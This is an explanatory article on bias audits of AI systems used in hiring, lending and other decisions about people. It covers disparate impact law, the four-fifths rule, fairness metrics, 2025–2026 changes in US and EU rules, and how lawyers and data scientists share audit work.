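# Bias audits of AI systems that make or shape decisions about people

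## What a bias audit is and what it compares

A bias audit is a documented test of whether an AI system's decisions or errors disadvantage a group protected by discrimination law more than others. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, lenders to approve loans, landlords to screen tenants, welfare agencies to select claims to investigate, and hospitals to decide who gets extra care. The calculation can be as simple as comparing the percentage of male applicants and the percentage of female applicants that a hiring tool recommended. Judging whether a difference is justified is harder and takes more than arithmetic.

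Suppose an employer has 200 applicants for a job as a warehouse supervisor, 100 men and 100 women. It licenses a screening tool that scores each résumé from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone below 60 before a manager opens the file. The company that builds or sells the tool is the vendor, and the employer, which uses it on people, is the deployer. The tool passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women, although it has no data field for sex. Sex is a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, as are race, age and disability. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that, under the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, any such screen must measure what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act's employment rules.

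### How bias gets into the tool

The gap of 20 applicants could have come from several places. An auditor has to find out which, because the repair differs.

Training data is the usually suspected source of bias, because a model fitted to past records reproduces the patterns in them. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) discuss a résumé tool that Amazon developed and, by its own account, never used. It marked applicants down for playing in a women's chess team or attending an all-women's college. They note that the tool was not necessarily less accurate for women, since its scores reflected Amazon's history of hiring mostly men for technical roles. Having too little data on a group can also make a system less accurate for that group. In the *Gender Shades* study, which the same paper discusses, commercial software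 for reading a person's gender from a photograph failed most often on darker-skinned women, mainly because the training sets contained too few of them.

The target is the outcome that the vendor sets the model to predict. If the target is "hired", the model predicts what earlier managers decided, which is at best a partial record of who would have done the job well. High accuracy then shows only how closely the model's predictions match those managers' decisions. A better target, such as later job performance, would help with that, but not where fewer suitable women applied because people had discouraged women from entering the trade. Auditors should distinguish, as Weerts and colleagues do, between data that measures reality badly and a reality that is itself unequal.

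Deleting the field for sex leaves in place other inputs that carry information about it. An input that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it is called a proxy. A postcode can be a proxy for race. A minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, a rule considered by the EU's Court of Justice, excludes most women. An applicant's previous salary carries the existing pay gap into the next job. A model can also use a protected characteristic directly, as when the Dutch tax administration made Dutch citizenship an input to a model that scored childcare benefit claims for fraud risk.

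The remaining routes depend on how and where the deployer uses the tool. Suppose the warehouse tool would pass 80 men and 72 women if the threshold were 50 instead of 60. The gap would shrink from 20 people to 8, with the same model and the same scores. The effect of a score also depends on what people do with it. In the Dutch case, high-scoring claims went to officials for closer checking, so part of the harm depended on how the officials treated those claims. An employer can use a score as a simple pass or fail, or it can rank everyone and interview from the top. Under US federal guidelines on employee selection, which the EEOC (2024) prints among its regulations, evidence good enough to support pass-fail use may not be good enough to support ranking. A tool that works on the people whose records trained it may also work badly on a different pool of applicants, or on the same pool five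 years later. A vendor can observe little of this when it tests its product before sale.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

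The second idea comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before the Civil Rights Act took effect, it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other departments. When the company ended that policy in 1965, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. It also added two aptitude tests for new hires on the day the Act took effect. Both requirements applied regardless of race, but the 1960 census showed that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included these two.

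The Court accepted that the company may not have intended to discriminate, since it had offered to pay two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish school. But the Court ruled against the requirements because the company had never studied whether they related to the work, and white employees without diplomas, hired under the old rules, continued to do the same jobs well and earn promotions. A test, the Court wrote, must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract." A general "employability" score sold to every kind of employer conflicts with that standard.

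A disparate impact claim now has three steps. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) sets them out, following the text of Title VII, the employment part of the Act.

1. The person suing shows a disparity: the practice has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The employer can answer with a business justification, by showing that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
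3. If the employer manages that, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

For the warehouse tool, the 60 and the 40 belong to the first step, and evidence that high scorers make better supervisors belongs to the second. The threshold of 50 might matter at the third, if supervisors hired at that level turn out to do the job about as well. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer that has to validate a selection procedure should look for versions with less impact as part of the same study, rather than leave that search to the opponent.

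An attempt to avoid disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted. The Court found this to be disparate treatment because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise have faced disparate impact liability (Xiang and Raji, 2019, *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*). Some scholars concluded that correcting a biased algorithm after the fact might be illegal. Others read the case more narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam, while most people scored by an algorithm have not prepared in this way.

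European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, a slightly different division from that between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination does not require intent, so it covers more than disparate treatment does, and the law excuses it only in a few listed situations. It also covers proxies that are inseparable from a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice treats a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, and Weerts and colleagues suggest that a penalty for attending an all-women's college might also count. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation using it cannot show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

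In Europe, once the complainant has raised a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof passes to the other side. "Necessary" means that an organisation has to use a less discriminatory way of reaching the same aim if one exists, whereas in the United States the person suing has to produce that alternative. Statistics also matter less in Europe. A Dutch student complained that a face check in her university's online exam software kept failing, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that her experience, together with published research on face recognition, was enough to require the university to prove that it had not broken the law.

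### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system recommends or approves. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In the warehouse example the rates are 60 out of 100 for men and 40 out of 100 for women, so the impact ratio for women is

0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from the EEOC's guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. The warehouse tool's ratio is below 0.8. At the threshold of 50, the ratio would be 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9, and the tool would pass. In *Griggs*, the ratio is 0.35 for the high school figures and 0.10 for the test results.

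A low ratio is a reason to investigate, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still show adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. When the numbers are small, a ratio below 0.8 may not show it. For example, if three of five applicants in one group succeed and two of five in the other, the ratio is 0.67, but one more success in the second group would raise it to 1.

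*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the 0.8 figure to California in 1972 and finds no official reason for it. According to one account of the drafting, the number was a compromise between a camp that wanted 70% and one that wanted 90%, and it suited officials who could not run statistical tests on every case. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978, when the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to sort them. The agencies said at the time that they did not mean the rule as a legal definition. The EEOC now plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, but the statute and its three steps do not depend on them. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda gives January 2027 as the effective date.

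### Why a fairness metric is not a legal finding

Computer scientists nevertheless turned the rule of thumb into a definition. In the version that Watkins and Chen criticise, a set of decisions "has disparate impact" if the minority group's selection rate divided by the majority group's is 0.8 or less. Several popular fairness-testing toolkits compute this ratio. The guidelines, however, divide by the selection rate of whichever group has the highest. Because the formula always divides by the majority's rate, a tool that selected the minority at a much higher rate than the majority would score well above 1 and raise no flag, although, as Xiang and Raji stress, US law on race and sex protects majorities too.

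Watkins and Chen argue that a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Judges give more weight to significance tests, which ask whether chance could explain the gap, and one federal court has refused to accept a passing ratio as a defence. Someone also has to choose a comparison group before calculating anything. If women say that a fire department passes them over in Brooklyn, the department's share of women could be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Claims have failed because the comparison group was too broad. Courts then consider causation, justification and alternatives, which selection rates do not measure.

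Demographic parity, the simplest metric, requires equal selection rates. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, so the tool should reject the same share of capable men as capable women, and pass the same share of unsuitable men as unsuitable women. Equal calibration requires that a given score, such as 70, correspond to the same chance of doing the job well in every group. A base rate is the share of a group for whom the records show the predicted outcome, here good performance. When base rates differ between groups, a tool generally cannot satisfy all three metrics at once. Choosing one means judging which differences between groups justify unequal results. Weerts and colleagues write that anyone who asks what value a metric must reach to comply with the law will mostly hear some form of "it depends".

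An impact ratio alone doesn't prove whether an employer discriminated, even when the ratio is perfect. Suppose the employer keeps the threshold at 60 for men but lowers it to 54 for women, so that 60 men and 60 women pass. The impact ratio is exactly 1, but a man who scored 57 and lost his chance to a woman with the same score has a clear complaint of disparate treatment.

### Who carries out the audit

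The developer's own team can see the most, including the training data, the target, the inputs, and the versions it discarded, but it often cannot see where each customer sets the threshold. In the United States, lawyers may direct this internal testing in the hope that it will be covered by attorney-client privilege, which lets a client withhold communications made to obtain legal advice from an opponent.

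An auditor hired by the vendor or deployer sees only what the client agrees to share, which may be the whole model or just a spreadsheet of past decisions. An outside auditor, whether a person or a firm, is independent only if it did not build, sell or use the system it tests and has no stake in the result beyond its fee.

Outsiders who work without the company's consent see the system's outputs and any records they can obtain. Some run matched tests, submitting applications that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic, such as a first name. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on standards for AI auditors, explains that outputs alone can be hard to interpret because, while anyone can check whether a calculator adds two numbers correctly, it is close to impossible to separate the effects of essays, grades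 and extracurricular activities in an admissions algorithm. Even so, when Twitter introduced automatic photo cropping in 2020, users soon noticed from the cropped pictures alone that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed this.

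## Which laws require, reward or discourage a bias audit

Before testing anything, an auditor has to find out which rules apply. That depends on what the system decides, where the people it scores live or work, and whether the client sells the system or uses it. If the warehouse employer hires supervisors in Chicago, Los Angeles, Denver and Rotterdam with the same tool and threshold, its legal risk differs from city to city even if the gap between men and women is identical in all four.

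Few laws require a company to run a bias audit. Most prohibit unjustified disparities and leave the company to find out whether it has any. The main rules in December 2026 were as follows.

| Place | Rule | Decisions covered | Is testing required? | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Title VII | Employment | No, but employers must keep records of a procedure's impact | In force |
| US | Fair Housing Act | Housing, including home loans | No | In force |
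| US | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | No | Narrower regulation since July 21, 2026 |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Employment, education, lending, insurance, health care, public benefits | No, but notices and human review are | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Human Rights Act, AI amendment | Employment | No | January 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | Disparate impact rules | Employment, housing, credit, services open to the public | No | December 15, 2025 |
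| California | Civil Rights Council rules | Employment | No, but testing counts as evidence | October 1, 2025 |
| New York City | Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Yes, a yearly independent audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU | AI Act, high-risk rules | Hiring, credit, public benefits and others | Yes, mainly by the vendor | December 2, 2027 |

### The federal case against disparate impact

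President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 set out to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the EEOC then planned to close, by September 30, 2025, almost all pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The firm expects the agency to answer new complaints of this kind with a right-to-sue letter, which lets workers go to court at their own expense.

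On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department gave a constitutional argument for this policy in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The Office argues that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so if any such gap can lead to a lawsuit, employers have a strong incentive to equalize outcomes by choosing people by race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office reasons that the government therefore may not push private employers to do so. Its main example is the New Haven firefighter exam from *Ricci*. In the Office's view, even a change that is neutral on its face is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

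The Office applies the same objection to testing for adverse impact. The EEOC's guidelines call for a validation study, meaning evidence that a selection procedure relates to job performance, only where the procedure has an adverse impact. But an employer often cannot know whether a procedure has an adverse impact without comparing groups, so the Office argues that the guidelines make employers examine almost everything they do by race. It also counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of validation study and argues that such burdens make quotas more tempting.

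The Office doesn't conclude that disparate impact disappears from Title VII. It reads the statute as a device for detecting hidden intent, and it narrows each of the three steps of a claim:

- The person suing must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related.
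- A proposed alternative must work equally well, with its cost taken into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the claim fails.

On that reading, the warehouse employer could probably defend its threshold of 60 without data showing that high scorers make better supervisors.

### What the opinion leaves in place

The opinion is weakest in how it fits the text of the statute. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court put the burden of persuasion on business justification on workers, and Congress moved it to employers in 1991. The Office acknowledges this but still takes its strict test for alternatives partly from *Wards Cove*, even though the 1991 Act requires the concept of an alternative to follow the law as it stood the day before that decision. The Office takes its lenient test for business justification from a housing case, and the housing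 statute lacks Title VII's phrase "job related for the position in question". *Griggs* is also difficult for the Office to explain, because the lower courts in that case had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its new tests still created a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

Recent Supreme Court decisions also support the argument. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court limited a voting rights provision about discriminatory results to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants Title VII limited in the same way. *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, predicts that the constitutional dispute will come very soon.

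The DOJ opinion does not bind judges, who must follow Title VII and the Supreme Court's precedents until Congress or the Court changes the law. Lawyers disagree about whom it does bind. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Either way, workers can still bring disparate impact claims, as Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) points out.

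The Office also leaves out age discrimination, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. The law therefore has not changed for an auditor who tests a hiring tool's effect on older applicants. The Office also accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, so a large unexplained gap between groups remains a legal risk even under its reading of the law.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), so a tenant can still challenge a landlord's screening score in court, though the Court warned against imposing liability for a statistical gap alone. Patients and benefit claimants have fewer options. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race discrimination by organisations that take federal money, including many hospitals and welfare agencies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can sue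 under it only over intentional discrimination. Patients and claimants depended on federal agencies to pursue disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

### What the EEOC has changed since June

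The EEOC is moving to repeal the guidelines in stages. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes two planned rules, one to withdraw the advice on judging selection procedures and another to end the duty to keep records of their impact. The agency has since sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Existing duties continue until a final rule takes effect. The White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of the record-keeping on June 24, 2026, for another three years, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants for their race and sex. The renewal does not prevent the EEOC from ending the duty sooner.

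Since 1966, a separate rule has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the sex and race of their workers in ten job categories. In July, the EEOC proposed dropping these reports as unnecessary and burdensome (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*), and it has now voted 2-1 to do so (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Dropping them has a limited effect on audits of hiring tools, because the reports count people who already have jobs, and calculating a selection rate requires a count of applicants.

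Two other withdrawals affect audits more directly. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that on October 28 the EEOC voted to rescind its advice cautioning employers against relying on arrest and conviction records, which automated background checks often supply. On June 29 the agency rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had encouraged employers to analyse their own practices for adverse impact and act on what they found. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) stresses that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence. They may still run the analysis, but they have less protection when they act on the results.

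### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For decades Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, stated that an "effects test" (disparate impact) could apply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, reversed this effective July 21, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the Bureau reasoned that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic, and that those words do not refer to effects.

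An auditor still has to look for proxies. Under the new official commentary, a neutral input remains unlawful if the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. A model could use postcodes because they predict default, but not if emails show that the lender chose them to keep out Black borrowers. The federal regulator now focuses on the lender's reasons rather than the model's results, so an auditor needs the development records as well as the approval rates.

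The change may not last. Borrowers can sue under the Act, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Twenty-one state attorneys general opposed the rule. Greenberg Traurig notes that courts and state agencies read New York's and Illinois's own lending laws as covering disparate impact, and New York's financial regulator sent lenders a letter reminding them of this the day the rule was published. The Fair Housing Act also applies to home loans. A national lender that stopped testing in July would have been relying on one regulator's reading of just one of the laws that may apply to it.

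### Four states, four approaches

Colorado came closest to creating a general duty to test in the United States. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. On May 14, 2026, before the Act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, the legislature removed the duty of care, the deployers' risk management programmes and impact assessments, and the reports to the attorney general.

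Colorado's new law mostly gives rights to the people the system scores. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a deployer must give notice that it uses an automated tool for an important decision and, within 30 days of a bad outcome, explain the tool's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have the decision reviewed by someone with the authority to overturn it. Vendors must tell deployers about their training data and the system's known limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and most health care providers are largely exempt.

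SB 26-189 doesn't require a bias test, but it gives vendors and deployers a reason to run one. In a discrimination case under Colorado law, the court divides liability between them by relative fault, and the statute voids contract terms that shift that liability. A vendor would therefore want proof that it tested the tool and warned against a threshold of 60, while the employer would want to show that it checked the results in Denver. Colorado's older privacy law adds some pressure in lending, housing and insurance, where a company that profiles consumers must disclose whether it has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. SB 26-189's start date of January 1, 2027 was still open to challenge in May, because Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original Act and signalled that it might also ask the court to block the replacement.

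Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for such decisions. The statute has no provision on audits, but an employer can hardly know its tool's effect without measuring it.

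New Jersey wrote the disparate impact doctrine into its regulations in December 2025, as federal agencies were abandoning it. The rules, adopted by the state's Division on Civil Rights, cover housing, credit and jobs, and apply to automated tools. A company with customers or staff in New Jersey has to be ready to justify a disparity there, whatever happens to the EEOC's guidelines.

California rewards testing more clearly than any other state. Under its October 2025 employment rules, a court or agency hearing a claim about an automated system may consider "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing". The quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing are relevant, as are its results and the employer's response to them. The rules don't create a safe harbour, because no particular test guarantees a successful defence. A thorough audit from last spring helps the Los Angeles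 warehouse if the employer acted on the findings, but it helps the applicant if the employer made no changes.

### The European timetable

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, among others, as high-risk. Vendors of these systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Deployers must monitor the systems in use, and public bodies and lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. Vendors of hiring and credit systems generally certify their own compliance, so the Act does not create a general market for independent audits.

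These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes that the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026 and also widened the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias. Europe's discrimination law still applies during the delay. An applicant in Rotterdam could try today to shift the burden of proof to the employer, as the Dutch student did with her university. If the applicant succeeded, the employer would need evidence about the tool.

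### The risk of testing and the risk of not testing

Suppose the employer tests the tool at its American sites and finds an impact ratio of 0.67. It can no longer claim ignorance. If it keeps the threshold at 60, a rejected woman's lawyer may obtain the results and ask why nothing changed. If it lowers the threshold only for women, rejected men have a disparate treatment claim. Lowering it to 50 for everyone looks safest, and an employer can be liable under Title VII for refusing such an alternative. But the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as discrimination when its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and cites a court decision that applied similar reasoning to sex. An employer that takes both the statute and the opinion seriously therefore has reason to fear liability whether it keeps the threshold or lowers it for everyone.

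The Supreme Court left employers some room in *Ricci*, writing that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's mistake was to discard results that candidates had already earned. An employer that audits different thresholds before it scores any real applicants, and keeps evidence that supervisors hired at a threshold of 50 do the job well, has a business reason for its choice and doesn't take away a result anyone has earned.

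Some employers may prefer not to audit for bias, which saves money. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes labour economists as saying that fewer new clients had sought broad audits in recent years. The Department of Justice's press release on the opinion, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, encourages this by assuring businesses that they can use aptitude tests and background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because group outcomes differ. The economists and lawyers Bloomberg Government interviewed do not think the opinion removes employers' legal risk. One of them, Stefanie Camfield, advises clients that the decisions they make now are unlikely to reach court before President Trump's term ends, and that a new administration may return to the old priorities.

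Privilege may allow a company to withhold some test results from an opponent, but it is no defence for a company that has never tested. Employers must keep the data for as long as the record-keeping duty lasts, and anyone can use that data to calculate a selection rate. An employer that does not calculate its own impact ratio may first see it in the other side's expert report, with no study of its own to explain it.

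## How lawyers and data scientists work together during development

An employer that wants its own evidence before a dispute has to gather it while the vendor can still change the tool, and it needs both lawyers and data scientists to do so. Data scientists can calculate the gap between men and women in the warehouse tool's results, but they need a lawyer to say whether the law excuses it. Lawyers know the steps of a disparate impact claim, but few can tell whether another model would do the job as well. Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, and Shumpert, a managing director at Mosaic Data Science, list questions the two professions have to settle together: which data to use, which groups to test, which measure of fairness to apply, what result is good enough, and which repairs the law allows.

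### The interviews with US lenders

The best evidence on how companies divide this work comes from lending, where US firms have run anti-discrimination programmes for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations, for up to an hour each. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination, and almost all described a set procedure for testing models. The procedures varied widely. One engineer who had also worked as a regulator was not sure they had ever seen two institutions test in exactly the same way.

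The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and the sample includes nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator. People describing their employer's legal compliance may also flatter it or leave things out. The interviews show which practices exist and why staff think they exist, but not how common each practice is or whether it reduced disparities.

### Purpose and target

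Managers decide what the model is for, and data scientists turn that purpose into a target the model can predict. Lawyers check whether the company may lawfully select people based on that target. Many lenders also rate each model's risk at this point to decide how much testing it needs. Models that affect customers more directly get higher ratings, so those that approve or price loans get a full disparate impact analysis and others get a lighter check. The warehouse tool would belong in the top category because it rejects people before a manager opens the file.

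The word "validated" causes misunderstandings because data scientists and employment lawyers use it differently. A data scientist validates a model by comparing its predictions with records held back from training. To an employment lawyer, the word refers to the job-performance studies in the EEOC's guidelines. A tool trained to predict who gets hired could pass the data scientist's check without any such study.

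A Massachusetts case against Earnest, a student lender, involved a target of this kind. In the settlement, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed one loan model at least partly to replicate decisions from its older refinancing business. Staff had picked the variables and weights in that business's model by hand, and until 2018 underwriters could override its recommendations with no written policy on when to do so. A new model could match those decisions closely without providing any evidence that they had been sound. Earnest denied the allegations and settled for $2.5 million in July 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

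### Data

Data scientists know who is in the training records and who is missing, and lawyers know which groups the law protects wherever the system will be used. Thompson and Shumpert give the example of a model that predicts heart disease from the records of mostly white men aged 50 to 60. It would probably underestimate the risk for everyone else. If the data scientists want to go ahead with the records they have, the lawyers have to say whether a label disclosing the gap or a human check would be enough, or whether the company must find better data and retrain the model.

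Lawyers and data scientists use the word "bias" differently. In statistics it means a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, while in discrimination law it means an unjustified disadvantage to a protected group. The European police height rule excludes most women even when the tape measure is perfectly accurate and therefore has no statistical bias. A model that overrates every applicant by five points is statistically biased, but it does not change anyone's place in the ranking. A lawyer who hears that a model is unbiased should ask which meaning the speaker intends.

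### Review of inputs

Lenders usually begin by checking the list of inputs for protected characteristics and asking whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They then calculate how closely each input correlates with a protected characteristic. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often sort the inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Red inputs are not allowed in a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

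For the warehouse tool, sex would be red and a forklift certificate would be green. Postcode would be yellow at best, and in Illinois the lawyers might well make it red because of the state's rule on zip codes. Data scientists should supply the correlations, but lawyers should assign the colours, because two inputs with the same correlation can differ in how well the company can justify them.

The input at the centre of the Earnest case was the average loan default rate among former students of an applicant's college, which the US Department of Education publishes. Earnest's refinancing model used it until September 2017. The state alleges that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. Reviewers relying on intuition alone would probably have approved it, because it sounds reasonable for a student lender. Earnest also automatically rejected anyone without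 at least a green card before assessing their ability to repay. This rule was separate from the models' scores, so a review of only the models' inputs would have missed it.

Engineers often call any measurable stand-in a "proxy", as in "postcode is a good proxy for commuting time". Lawyers take the word as an admission of intentional discrimination, which the CFPB's new lending rule still forbids. The engineer should write down what the postcode stands for and why the model needs it.

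The lists can miss harmful combinations of inputs, because reviewers judge each input separately and a model combines them. Several harmless-looking facts on a résumé may together reveal an applicant's sex. Even so, one lawyer's firm often didn't test the results of common types of model if the inputs were ordinary credit data, partly because the staff weren't sure what they would change. Reviewing inputs is not a substitute for testing outcomes, since even ordinary credit data can produce large gaps between groups.

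### Metric and threshold

Data scientists can say which comparisons the sample is large enough to support, and lawyers can say which ones a court or regulator would care about. The lenders in the study used impact ratios, differences between groups' average scores, and estimates of how much belonging to a group changes the chance of approval. They looked for gaps that were statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

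One lawyer's institution instead checked whether the model's predictions made existing differences in default worse. Suppose that 10% of white borrowers and 15% of Black borrowers had defaulted. A model that predicted 10% and 15% would count as having "low fair lending risk", even if it turned down many more Black applicants. The comparison shows whether the model agrees with the records, but not whether past discrimination affected those records or whether another model could lend as safely with a smaller gap in approvals. A manager who sees "low risk" on a slide could easily conclude that this gap is small.

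Teams also tend to test only the groups that regulators ask about. According to one engineer, lenders mostly tested for race and sex because they believed this satisfied regulators, although the law protects several other characteristics. Testing more groups makes bias harder to fix, since a change that helps one group can hurt another.

In a meeting about the warehouse tool, "threshold" could mean the passing score of 60, the impact ratio of 0.8 that triggers a review, or the loss of accuracy that the vendor will accept in exchange for a smaller gap. The team should write down all three numbers before it looks at any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite model.

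### Whether builders may see the test results

Many lenders separate the people who build a model from the people who test it for discrimination. The testers have data on sex and race, though race is usually estimated. The builders don't see that data, and at some firms they don't see the test results either. One engineer said that when a model failed, the testers told the builders to change it, but the builders didn't know what to change because they weren't allowed to see the analysis. The two teams then went back and forth over how to fix it.

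The legal worry behind this is disparate treatment. If the builders never had data on anyone's race, an opponent will struggle to argue that they put race into the model. One lawyer said people in the industry don't think they are allowed to use demographic data directly when they build a model, even to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading of the law, though they leave the legal argument to others. Lenders have had little reason to test it, because regulators generally accepted the separation and never fully endorsed the newer methods.

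The arrangement was less of a burden when models were small and a team could rebuild one quickly. One lawyer said that explaining a complex model well enough for another team to test it takes a lot of time. An outside adviser said that a firm in effect needs two complete modelling teams. One engineer made little progress in getting data scientists to consider fairness while building models, and left the company partly for that reason.

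Separating the builders from the testers also gives less legal protection than its defenders hope. The builders may not know anyone's race, but the company still orders the change because of a test result about race. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to an employer's purpose in making a neutral change, and separating the teams does not change that purpose. The separation does provide an independent check, because the testers are not judging their own work.

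Some firms have looked for ways to let builders test for bias without seeing anyone's race or ethnicity. At one institution, builders can run an "automatic bias estimator" that reports some disparity results. The firm caps the number of runs because repeated queries leak information. If removing postcode shrinks the gap sharply and removing job title doesn't change it, the builder has learned that postcode tracks race. The lawyer who described the tool said that after 150 such runs, a builder would have a "backhanded way of getting to the demographic information". The cap reduces that risk but also limits how many fixes a builder can try.

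Three interviewees described a newer arrangement in which one team does both jobs in sequence. The team builds the best-performing model it can, "draws a line", and only then tests for disparate impact. Some firms also specify who on the team does the testing. This seems the better choice for the warehouse tool. The vendor would have a dated copy of a model built without using anyone's sex, and the people who received the test results would know how to act on them. However, a team that has just finished its best model will be inclined to defend it, so someone outside the team should still review the tests.

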